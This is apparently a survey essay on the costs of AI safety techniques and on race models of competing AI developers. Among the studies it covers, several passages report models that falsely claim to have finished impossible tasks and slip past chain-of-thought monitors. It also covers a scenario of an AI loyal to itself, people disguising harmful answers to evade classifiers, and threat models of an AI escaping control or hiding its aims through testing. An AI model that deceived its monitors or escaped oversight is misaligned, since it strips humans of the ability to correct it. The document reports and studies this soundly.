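Sun, Liu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, using 1,024 chips. Its score on MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The share of harmful requests it handled safely rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the share where its reasoning also correctly identified the danger rose from 38% to 73%. This is encouraging because most of the other experiments used models less than a twentieth the size of DeepSeek-R1. However, DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025 and is far behind the models that frontier developers now sell.

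Results from smaller models don't show a trend clear enough to predict how far scores would fall in a model a hundred times larger. Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen models of three sizes on the same safety data without their projection. Scores for following instructions fell by 5.4 points in the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 3.3 points in the 3-billion model and 7 points in the 7-billion model.

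### Unequal costs across languages

Most of these tests are in English. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) asked whether people who use other languages lose more when a developer adds safety training. They studied four open-weight models with 27 to 72 billion parameters: Llama-3.3, Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

The baseline was a helpful model without its safety training. The researchers approximated it by altering each model's parameters to remove a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal, which leaves most of the model's other abilities intact. They then asked both versions harmless but sensitive-sounding questions in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Another AI model, GPT-5-mini, picked the more helpful answer in each pair. The researchers measured the helpfulness lost to safety training as the share of pairs in which GPT-5-mini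 picked the answer from the version without safeguards.

In Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3, safety training lowered answer quality more in the other languages than in English, while in Llama-3.3 the differences were smaller. Better protection didn't explain the gap. In most of the models, safety training protected Chinese speakers about as well as English speakers but lowered answer quality more in Chinese. In many other cases, protection was weaker and the loss of quality was greater than in English.

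Refusals accounted for most of the loss on the hardest set of questions. On the other two sets, the safer version refused only slightly more often, but its answers tended to be less comprehensive and contain fewer practical details. A customer might not notice this without seeing the other version's answer, and a study that counted only refusals would find almost no alignment tax on these two sets.

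Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern. In comparisons judged by GPT-5-mini, the version without safeguards won 57% in English but an average of 48% across Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. Yoon and colleagues think Qwen3's safety training often fails to take effect outside English, so it lowers response quality less in those languages but also protects users less.

To check that their way of removing the safeguards hadn't caused this result, they trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model from its pretrained version. The copies differed only in 20,000 training examples, which were English safety data for one and ordinary instructions for the other. English again had the highest tax, 58% against an average of 42%. A developer that tests only in English could therefore underestimate the tax on its other customers, or mistake a lack of protection for a low tax.

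### Training against misalignment

The alignment tax of teaching a model to refuse requests is poor evidence about the tax of preventing misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* is one of the few studies to measure both a change in misaligned choices and the alignment tax of producing that change.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They added synthetic documents to one model's training text. These documents made up about 1% of the total and showed AI systems facing high-stakes decisions and acting as their developers would want. The researchers then gave the models short scenarios that offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

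The ordinary model chose the misaligned action in 45% of the scenarios, and the model trained on the extra documents did so in 9%. The researchers had written documents about these situations, so they also tested the models on scenarios the documents didn't cover, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The difference remained after later training in following instructions. When a prompt asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the other model 9%.

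The model trained with the extra documents throughout averaged 45% on seven tests of general ability, compared with 49% for the ordinary model. The loss was about two points when the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth of the initial training or in a short extra stage afterwards. On an easy science test, these late versions did almost as well as the ordinary model, which scored 85%, while the version with documents throughout scored 74%. Adding the documents late also saves a developer from repeating a full training run, which took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip.

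The researchers trained each model only once, so they can't tell how much of a two-point or four-point loss is random variation. The benefit is also uncertain, because the models only chose between two written options and didn't have to act on their choice. The models were far too weak to carry out a complicated deception. A stronger model might select the aligned answer and still behave differently when it had real tools and a long task.

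### The falling cost of classifiers

Some safeguards also cost developers money every time somebody uses a model. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate AI systems that check prompts and answers for dangerous information, particularly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Although they guard against misuse rather than misalignment, they show how quickly engineers can make a working safeguard cheaper.

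Anthropic tested the original version of its classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on 5,000 conversations with its assistant Claude. The classifiers increased the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about one conversation in 260. They also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported a system that used much less compute. People had learnt to disguise harmful answers so that they looked innocent on their own, so the team first strengthened the safeguard by having one classifier read each answer together with the prompt. This increased the compute needed for classification by about 50%. The team then found ways to cut it to less than a fortieth of that amount.

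Much of the saving came from using a larger classifier only on suspicious conversations. The new system finds these with a linear probe, a simple formula that looks for signs of danger in the numbers the model uses to represent text internally. The probe adds almost no computation because the model already calculates those numbers as it writes. Newer and more efficient models also helped, though Anthropic would presumably have developed those anyway.

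Together, the 50% increase and the fortyfold reduction mean the new system uses less than 4% of the original classifiers' computing power. If the 23.7% figure carried over exactly, the new system would add about 1% to the cost of running a model. Refusals also fell, to 0.05% of traffic, or one conversation in 2,000. Even so, in more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found any one method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

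A rival that rejected classifiers as too expensive in early 2025 would have had much less reason to do so a year later. However, Cunningham and colleagues were trying to detect content that people can describe fairly clearly, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. A developer can write examples of such instructions and train a classifier on them. Reliable examples of an AI concealing its aims are much harder to produce, because nobody has a confirmed list of cases to copy.

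### The price of readable reasoning

Developers can check a reasoning model for concealed aims by reading what it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to keep this reasoning informative. Unlike most research on safety training, the paper used a frontier developer's own models.

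*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, measures how well a second AI can detect something specific, such as cheating on a programming task, by reading a model's reasoning. The monitor's score is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it correctly clears. A monitor that caught 80% of the cheating and cleared 90% of the honest work would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that guessed at random would score 0.25. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only a model's actions and final answers.

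Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. To study the tradeoff, OpenAI trained models of several sizes, the largest with about 100 times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. A small model that reasoned at length could match the ability of a large one that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. But it needed more computing power for each answer, which is one form of the monitorability tax.

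The other form appears when a developer has a fixed amount of computing power for each answer. It could let the large model reason for longer and get the best performance, or let the small model reason for even longer and get slightly worse performance but much better monitoring. OpenAI thinks developers may eventually have to accept this loss of performance to deploy AI safely in high-stakes settings.

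OpenAI gives no overall figure for either form of the tax, and its experiments don't measure some drawbacks, such as the longer time customers may have to wait for a small model to finish reasoning. The company trained each model only once. It tested the models' ability on mathematics, science and coding, which closely resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off might be worse on unfamiliar work.

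A developer might also have to pass up the savings from shorter reasoning. It pays for the computing power behind every word of reasoning, so it has a commercial reason to reward brevity during training. Guan and colleagues warn that this could teach models to compress their thoughts or leave out anything they don't need for the answer. They found no meaningful overall decline in monitorability during two of OpenAI's large training runs, but they could not rule one out at greater scale. OpenAI has since published results for models including GPT-5.4 Thinking and released some of its monitorability tests, so other developers can run them on their own models.

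Even a developer that accepted the tax could miss some deception. In one group of tests, Guan and colleagues gave models tasks that were impossible because tools or information were missing. Some models falsely claimed to have finished, and the monitor reading their reasoning missed some of those lies. The researchers suggest that a model probably doesn't need to reason in writing to tell such a simple lie.

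## Why a competitor may decline to pay

Suppose five firms sell similar AI systems and could all use the same safety technique. Adopting it costs a firm 10. Each firm that skips it might cause an accident, and that risk imposes an expected loss of 4 on every firm, including the one that skipped it. The table shows one firm's total loss, depending on what the other four do.

| Other firms that skip the technique | Loss if this firm adopts | Loss if this firm skips |
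|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 14 | 8 |
| 2 | 18 | 12 |
| 3 | 22 | 16 |
| 4 | 26 | 20 |

A firm that skips the technique saves 10 and causes a total expected loss of 20, but 16 of that loss falls on its competitors. Its own expected losses rise by only 4, so it is always better off by 6 if it skips. If all five firms reason this way, each has an expected loss of 20, although universal adoption would have cost each of them only 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if no firm is reckless or badly informed.

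Adoption becomes the best choice for each firm if the tax falls below 4, or if non-adopters face a penalty of more than 6. Even if the tax were halved to 5, every firm would still do better by skipping the technique. An agreement among some of the firms would be fragile. If three of them adopted the technique, each would lose 18 instead of the 20 it loses when none adopt, but any one of the three could cut its loss to 12 by dropping out.

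Competition for customers makes the problem worse. Suppose skipping the technique also lets a firm take sales worth 3 from its rivals. Firms would then adopt the technique only if the tax fell below 1 or the penalty rose above 9. If all five skipped it, their gains in sales would cancel out and each would still lose 20.

### Racing to the precipice

In the example, firms either adopt a technique or skip it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models several teams that race to build the first very powerful AI and choose how careful to be. Each team has a capability, c, and picks a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

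A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability just under s − Δ, so that is the most it can expect from overtaking. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

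s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e when its lead, Δ, is less than e. If Δ is at least e, it can take every precaution and still win.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. To overtake, the laggard would have to reduce its own safety to just under 0.05, which would make winning worth just under 0.05 to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − 0.8) × 0.25 = 0.05 to the laggard, so it gains nothing by overtaking. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise the leader's safety to 0.5.

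The leader wins this race, but it would also have won if both teams had taken every precaution. Its expected payoff would then have been 1 instead of 0.25, and the laggard's 0.2 instead of 0.05. As in the example of the five firms, both teams would prefer a careful race, but neither can bring one about alone.

A lead of 0.2 here means a fifth of the speed a company would lose by being totally safe, so benchmark scores alone are not enough to calculate it. Two companies with nearly equal scores might be far apart on this scale if precautions slowed them down very little.

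Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams can make disaster more likely. In their model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum that reflects how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. With the maximum and the enmity both set at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five if teams know everyone's capabilities. If no team knows even its own capability, it rises from 50% to 80%.

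Adding teams makes the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take large risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors than against one.

Surprisingly, the race was always safest when no team knew any team's capability, including its own. A leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the enmity between them and on how much capability matters.

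### Luck and information about rivals

The precipice model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Real research involves more luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the result of a race between two states uncertain. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

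e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, but 98% of the time if m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety improves a state's chance of winning by more.

This change partly reverses the earlier result about information. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart and cut precautions sharply if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so in most races public knowledge of capabilities is safer than each state knowing only its own. They cite the Manhattan Project, which went ahead partly because the United States didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would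 have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

The model also allows for the loser to cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions affect everyone's safety, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state can leave some of the precautions to the other. This makes the model more like the case of the five firms, where every system in use adds to the danger.

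A laggard does not always take more risk than the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a state would use a new technology before learning how to reduce its dangers. It finds that when the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard takes that risk only if it catches up with the leader.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and offered a chance to catch up, and participants who were behind were more likely to choose it. Participants also responded to their opponent's last move, so their attitudes to risk alone didn't explain their choices. The experiment supports the idea that competition itself makes people less careful, although a simplified game is weak evidence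 about a company with lawyers, a board and billions of dollars at stake.

### Why cheaper safety can buy more speed

Reducing the tax works for the five firms once it is low enough, but those firms can't respond to a safer product by taking new risks. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) provides an interactive model of developers that can respond this way.

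Suppose a company can sell an AI agent that needs approval for every purchase and has a 2% chance of a serious accident, or one that buys without approval and has a 4% chance. It considers 2% acceptable, so it sells the cautious agent. A new technique then halves both risks. The company could keep selling the cautious agent at a 1% risk, or switch to the more independent agent, which is worth more to customers and now carries a 2% risk. If its rivals switch, it has a strong reason to follow. If all of them switch, every company has adopted the technique and the products are as dangerous as before.

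Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the model's interactive version, calls this risk compensation. Seat belts and bicycle helmets may also encourage people to take more risks, but the added risk usually cancels only part of the safety benefit. Competition can make the effect much stronger for AI, because a company that keeps all the extra safety may lose to one that trades it for performance. Total risk could even rise, but only under assumptions that the group thinks are very unlikely to hold in practice.

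Risk compensation disappears if companies have already pushed performance about as far as they can. They then have no easy way to trade added safety for speed, so a safety improvement reduces the risk. Oddly, this means a small improvement may help most when companies care little about safety, since those companies are the most likely to be at the limit. The model leaves out the possibility that a safety technique will help researchers raise the limit, in which case some risk compensation would return.

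Adoption is therefore an incomplete measure of success. A survey might show that every company uses a technique, but not whether they use its benefits to make their products safer or more powerful.

### Computing costs and subsidies

Developers buy both safety and performance with computing power, so its price affects how much of each they produce. In their model of this choice, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, used two equations:

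performance = B × (computing power spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power spent on safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster. A and B measure how productive its research is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. When the safety tax, θ, is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe.

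If computing power gets cheaper, developers buy more of it for both safety and performance. Doubling both amounts multiplies safety by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, safety falls by about 29%, because the system's greater performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. If θ is 0.5 instead, safety rises by about 19%. In a race between identical developers, a higher price for computing power therefore makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β, and makes one more likely if the tax is lower than that.

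Jensen and colleagues also considered subsidising some developers but not others. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make the chance of a disaster arbitrarily small, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can be careful without falling behind. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. For example, helping a laggard catch up narrows the gap between competitors, which encourages both to cut precautions when the tax is high.

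Subsidising a developer is usually beneficial if that developer believes safety is much harder to achieve than its competitors do, but often makes the race less safe if the developer is only slightly more cautious. Governments would find this difficult to apply because they would have to judge how cautious each company really was. In the model, a subsidy large enough to remove all danger would also determine who wins the race.

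### How unsafe habits spread

Companies often copy whoever seems to be doing well, and may not calculate the best response to every rival. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers that imitate the more successful among them. Some always take precautions, some never do, and some take them at first and then copy their opponent's last move. Precautions cost money and slow a developer down, but a developer that skips them might suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

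In a short race, the final prize matters much more than earnings along the way. Suppose unsafe development is 50% faster and carries a 50% risk of disaster. The table shows each developer's expected prize earnings per unit of time, compared with what it would earn if both developed safely.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 1 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 1.5 | 0.75 |

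Each developer does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both were safe. This is the same dilemma the five firms face, although here a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues report that their results for short races don't change if the developers share the harm.

The dilemma arises only at intermediate levels of risk. If unsafe developers are s times as fast as safe ones, developers as a group do better with precautions when the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/s, but safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers are 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers become unsafe even though all of them would gain from taking precautions. Below 33%, speed is better for everyone in the model, and above 78%, the danger is high enough to make developers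 careful without outside pressure.

As the number of developers grows, the upper threshold rises and the range in which safety spreads by itself can disappear. A larger group is more likely to include at least one developer that ignores precautions and wins.

Much longer races have different outcomes because developers earn most of their income during the race. Han and colleagues assumed that customers sometimes discover that a developer is unsafe and refuse to use its product for that round. If this happens often enough, or if disasters are likely enough, safe developers take over. In some long races with little risk, developers are even more cautious than would be best for them as a group.

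*To regulate or not* counts only the welfare of the developers in the race. If a disaster also harmed the public, precautions would be worth taking at risks well below 33%, and developers would neglect them against everyone's interest over a wider range of risks.

### Separating rivalry from shared danger

A developer might move too fast because it wants to beat its rivals or because other people bear most of the danger it creates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate these two causes. Gan considers three laboratories that each decide how much computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Their race starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

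The three competing laboratories finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule set the same research spending for all of them, at the level that was jointly best, they would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe. Removing the competition for the commercial prize closes more than 90% of the gap between these probabilities. In a milder scenario, where the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, removing that competition closes 69% of the corresponding gap.

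These percentages depend on which cause Gan removes first, because the two reinforce each other. Averaged over both orders, competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the gap in the dangerous version and 44% in the milder one. The averages also imply that making each laboratory bear all the danger it creates, without changing the prize, would close roughly 60% of the gap in the dangerous version and 80% in the milder one. A penalty equal to the full expected harm could therefore close much of the gap even if the laboratories kept competing fiercely.

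Gan based these figures on assumptions rather than on the behaviour of real companies. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would use half their computing power for research. For races shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition in the model produces that result. The decomposition shows that both causes can be large, but the exact shares deserve little confidence.

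If a single laboratory slows to the pace that would be best for the group, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the danger falls much less than it would under a common rule. This result resembles the example of the five firms.

### Markets without a finish line

Most of these models end when one developer wins, which describes the current AI industry poorly, since several companies sell similar products and the one in second place still earns billions. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield accept in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that being first may not be very valuable. Followers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the market and the regulations are clearer. If these advantages are large, a company loses less by taking its time.

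Companies can benefit from moving quickly even when their competition has no end point. Askell and colleagues describe a perpetual race in which companies try to stay ahead, and each has a reason to hurry if the gaps between them are small. The lack of an end point changes their incentives mainly because they have future profits to protect and time to respond to one another.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a market in which two firms earn money continuously, and each earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the better AI is more advanced than safety research can handle, a disaster may occur that permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time.

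If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable, because a firm would rather pause than endanger its future profits. Restraint is stable instead: both firms keep pace with safety research, and if one pulls ahead, the other races to catch up. Breaking away then gains a firm only a temporary lead and puts both in more danger. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are stable, so the outcome can depend on what each firm expects of the other.

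A small change to the example of the five firms shows how this is possible. Suppose the first firm to skip the technique causes an expected loss of 12 to everyone, and each additional one adds only 2. Each firm still pays 10 if all adopt and loses 20 if all skip. But if the other four adopt, a firm that skips loses 12 instead of paying 10, so it prefers to adopt. If even one other firm skips, adopting costs 10 and prevents a loss of only 2, so the firm prefers to skip too. The firms will therefore all adopt the technique if they trust one another to do so, and all skip it otherwise.

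*Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes firms in a similar position. When the risk is high compared with profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rival stops. If they can't observe each other well, they may both continue in the hope that the other will give up first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related argument that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities) may not be in a country's own interest, because the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look and racing makes opponents more likely to race.

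Restraint depends on firms being able to see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh found that it is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most capable systems before releasing them, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the precipice model, however, knowledge of a rival's capabilities can make the race more dangerous. The results differ because teams in the precipice model choose their precautions only once, so they can't use what they learn to punish a rival that abandons restraint.

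These results weaken the claim that competition always leads to neglect. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster ruins both firms and that the firms know how likely it is. A company that expected to survive a disaster, or that wrongly thought its system was safe, would have less reason to hold back.

### Customers, liability and reputation

In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that companies already have enough reason to make their AI safe. One reason he gave was that "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly called the choice between speed and safe products a false one. Zuckerberg also said that AI companies face "significant liability" for harm, and that each laboratory has the incentive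 and ability to move at a safe pace (ABC News, 2026, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*).

The argument is sound for many faults, because an agent that books the wrong flight or deletes a customer's files will lose business. If customers would pay the five firms 7 more for a safer product, the net tax would fall from 10 to 3, and each firm would adopt the technique without outside pressure. Jensen and colleagues also allow for this case, giving the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe, so the safety tax might be low or even negative.

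Many other industries also compete without abandoning safety. Drug companies, for instance, have a strong interest in reaching the market early, but they generally don't sacrifice safety to do so. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure together make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. That supports Zuckerberg's view that incentives can work, but regulation is one of those incentives, and very little of it was aimed at AI in 2019.

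Customers have less reason to pay for other people's safety than for their own. If a court buys biased software to predict whether defendants will reoffend, the bias harms the defendants rather than the court. A faulty car can injure pedestrians as well as its driver. A misaligned AI could also serve its owner well while harming other people, and those who never bought it can't punish the developer by switching to a competitor.

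Liability could fill this gap if developers had to pay for all the harm they caused. Suppose each of the five firms has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs every firm 400, which gives the expected loss of 4 in the original example. A firm that had to compensate the other four would expect to pay 1% of 1,600, or 16. This is more than the penalty of 6 needed to change its decision, so it would adopt the technique. But if it had only 500 left after the accident, its expected payment would be at most 5, and it would still skip the technique.

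Askell and colleagues make the same point about catastrophes, which could cost more than any company or insurer could pay. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online information, are too diffuse to trace to one developer. Others might fall on future generations, who can't sue anyone today. After a catastrophe on the scale of losing control of AI, there might be no functioning court to hear the case.

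Buyers also have to know which products are safe. They can't inspect aviation software themselves, and large AI models are harder to evaluate, even for their developers. Customers, like the people who rate a model's answers during training, can penalise only the faults they notice. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore weakest for hidden misalignment, which is also the kind that could lead to a loss of control.

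A company's reputation suffers only after people discover a failure. The threat of that damage can be a powerful incentive in a lasting market with frequent small accidents, but it is much weaker in a short race. Han and colleagues found that their results for short races stayed the same even when customers avoided an unsafe developer for the rest of the race, because the final prize was worth so much more than the lost sales. Waiting for failures is also a poor way to learn about dangers that could cause irreversible harm the first time.

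Companies may still be more careful than profit requires. Their employees and investors live with the effects of the companies' products like everyone else, and many of them care about those effects. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, assumed that companies seek only profit in order to study a pessimistic case, but said they did not find that assumption plausible. They also warned that treating companies this way could encourage them to behave that way.

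## Whether every developer has to adopt

Competition will probably lead some developers to adopt a safety technique and others to skip it. The danger depends on how their efforts combine. Every developer has to adopt the technique if one careless developer can undo the work of all the careful ones. Partial adoption is enough if the developers who adopt it can contain the one who doesn't.

### Weakest links, sums and best shots

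Economists ask a similar question about public goods, which are benefits that people share whether or not they helped provide them. They traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other rules. Under a weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, it equals the largest, as when a community needs to win one overwhelmingly important prize and anyone's attempt might succeed.

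Suppose three developers put 9, 9 and 1 units of effort into safety. The world gets 1 unit of protection under the weakest-link rule, 19 under the sum rule and 9 under the best-shot rule. An extra unit from the third developer would double protection under the weakest-link rule, where extra effort from the other two adds nothing. Under the best-shot rule, only an extra unit from one of those two would raise protection.

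AI safety involves all three rules. Inventing a technique is close to a best shot, because one laboratory's success can help everybody once the laboratory publishes it. Preventing an AI from escaping is closer to a weakest link if a single escaped system could overpower the rest of the world. Defending against such a system is closer to a sum, since many developers can find software flaws, repair them and watch for intruders.

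The rule also affects how hard each developer tries. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies Hirshleifer's rules to computer systems whose reliability depends on several people. Each person's expected payoff is

P(F) × v − c × x

where x is that person's own effort, c is the cost of each unit of effort, and v is what a working system is worth to them. F is everyone's combined effort under whichever rule applies, and P(F) is the probability that the system works. People add effort until another unit would cost them more than the extra reliability is worth to them.

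Suppose one developer would stop at 3 units of effort and another at 8. Under the sum rule, the second developer contributes all 8 and the first contributes nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, the second gains nothing by doing more than the first, so both contribute at most 3. They might contribute less, or nothing, because neither benefits from raising its effort alone. If one moves first and the other can see its choice, both contribute 3.

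Free riding is therefore harder under the weakest-link rule, because nobody can rely on others to do the work. Hirshleifer concluded that, compared with the sum rule, people neglect public goods less under the weakest-link rule and more under the best-shot rule. He thought this helped explain why people are often so unselfish in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the predicted pattern in experiments.

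These results complicate the idea that adoption is a bigger problem than invention. If inventing a safety technique is a best-shot problem, each laboratory has a reason to wait for another to pay for the research. If safety in use is a weakest-link problem, developers who understand this have a stronger reason to adopt than the five firms in the earlier example, where each firm that skipped the technique only added to the total loss.

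However, developers may disagree about the danger. Varian found that under the weakest-link rule, reliability depends on whoever has the least to gain from effort relative to its cost. A developer that doesn't believe AI could escape control sees little to gain, and its low effort makes the others' efforts less worthwhile too. When participants' costs differ, adding more participants makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include one with very high costs.

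### Ten developers with separate risks

Imagine ten developers, each of which might cause a global catastrophe in any given year. Nine use a safety technique that lowers their risk to 0.1% a year. The other doesn't use it and has a risk of 5%. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is one minus the chance that all ten developers avoid causing one:

1 − (0.999⁹ × 0.95) ≈ 5.9%

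The table compares this with what happens if researchers improve the technique, if the last developer adopts it, or if everyone adopts a technique that doesn't work very well.

| Situation | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nine adopters at 0.1%, one non-adopter at 5% | 5.9% | 45% |
| Nine adopters at 0.05%, one non-adopter at 5% | 5.4% | 43% |
| Ten adopters at 0.1% | 1.0% | 10% |
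| Ten adopters at 5% | 40% | 99% |

Halving the risk from all nine adopters reduces the total risk only slightly, because the non-adopter causes most of it. Persuading that developer to use the existing technique removes more than four-fifths of the total.

The total risk in this example is roughly the sum of the developers' individual risks, because those risks are small and independent. It resembles a weakest-link problem because one developer's risk is fifty times as large as each of the others'. If two of the ten developers skip the technique, the yearly risk is 10.5%, and persuading one of them to adopt it lowers the risk to 5.9%. Under a strict weakest-link rule, persuading one would achieve nothing as long as the other held out. If the risks add up, it is worth persuading some careless developers even when others will never adopt the technique.

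In the last row of the table, all ten developers adopt a poor technique that leaves each of them with a 5% risk, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% a year. That is almost seven times the chance when nine developers adopt a good technique and one ignores it.

Most real techniques would fall in between. Suppose the technique leaves its nine adopters at 2.5% each and the non-adopter is still at 5%, for a total risk of 24.4%. Getting the last developer to adopt the technique lowers the total to 22.4%, but halving the adopters' risk lowers it to 15.2%. With these ten developers, the two improvements are about equally valuable when each adopter's risk is roughly 0.9%. Above that level, researchers would help more by improving the technique than by getting the last developer to use it, and below it the reverse is true.

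All these figures assume that a failure by any developer would be a catastrophe for everyone and that the other nine could do nothing to stop it.

### How one developer could endanger everyone

An unsafe factory mostly harms people nearby, but an AI system can copy itself. If a misaligned system escaped onto computers its developer didn't control, the damage could depend on how much computing power it obtained rather than on its developer's market share. A thief could also steal a careful developer's model and run it without safeguards, so even a laboratory that used every available safety technique could be the source of a dangerous system unless it also had excellent security.

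Attackers may have other advantages. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* examines whether AI that follows its owners' intentions could stop an AI capable of taking over the world. An attacker needs to find only one of the many weak points a defender has to protect. In the essay's assessment, biology currently favours attackers strongly and cybersecurity favours them moderately. Its assessments of propaganda and physical defence are less certain, and it describes all of them as speculative.

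The law could put defensive AIs at a further disadvantage against rogue ones. A rogue AI can break into servers, spend stolen money and hire people under false pretences. A defensive AI has an owner who is liable for what it does, so it may not be allowed to enter other people's computers even to remove an intruder. But its owner can lawfully give it money and staff, and the authorities are more likely to cooperate with it. A police force or an army could give a defensive AI wider powers, but people would need to be very confident that the AI was aligned.

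Defenders usually respond to uncertainty by adding layers of protection. If three independent safeguards each stop 80% of attacks, only 0.8% get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But an attack that avoids two of the safeguards succeeds 20% of the time. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* makes a similar point, which it calls the "single domain theorem". If winning in one area, such as biological weapons, is enough to take over, an AI that can win there defeats the whole defence, however strong it is in other areas.

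This is true almost by definition, but the essay doesn't settle the difficult question of whether any area is like that. In its own fictional example, an AI with access to warehouse systems hides its aims well enough to pass every test before release, but monitoring software later detects unusual activity, and people contain the AI before it can consolidate its access.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

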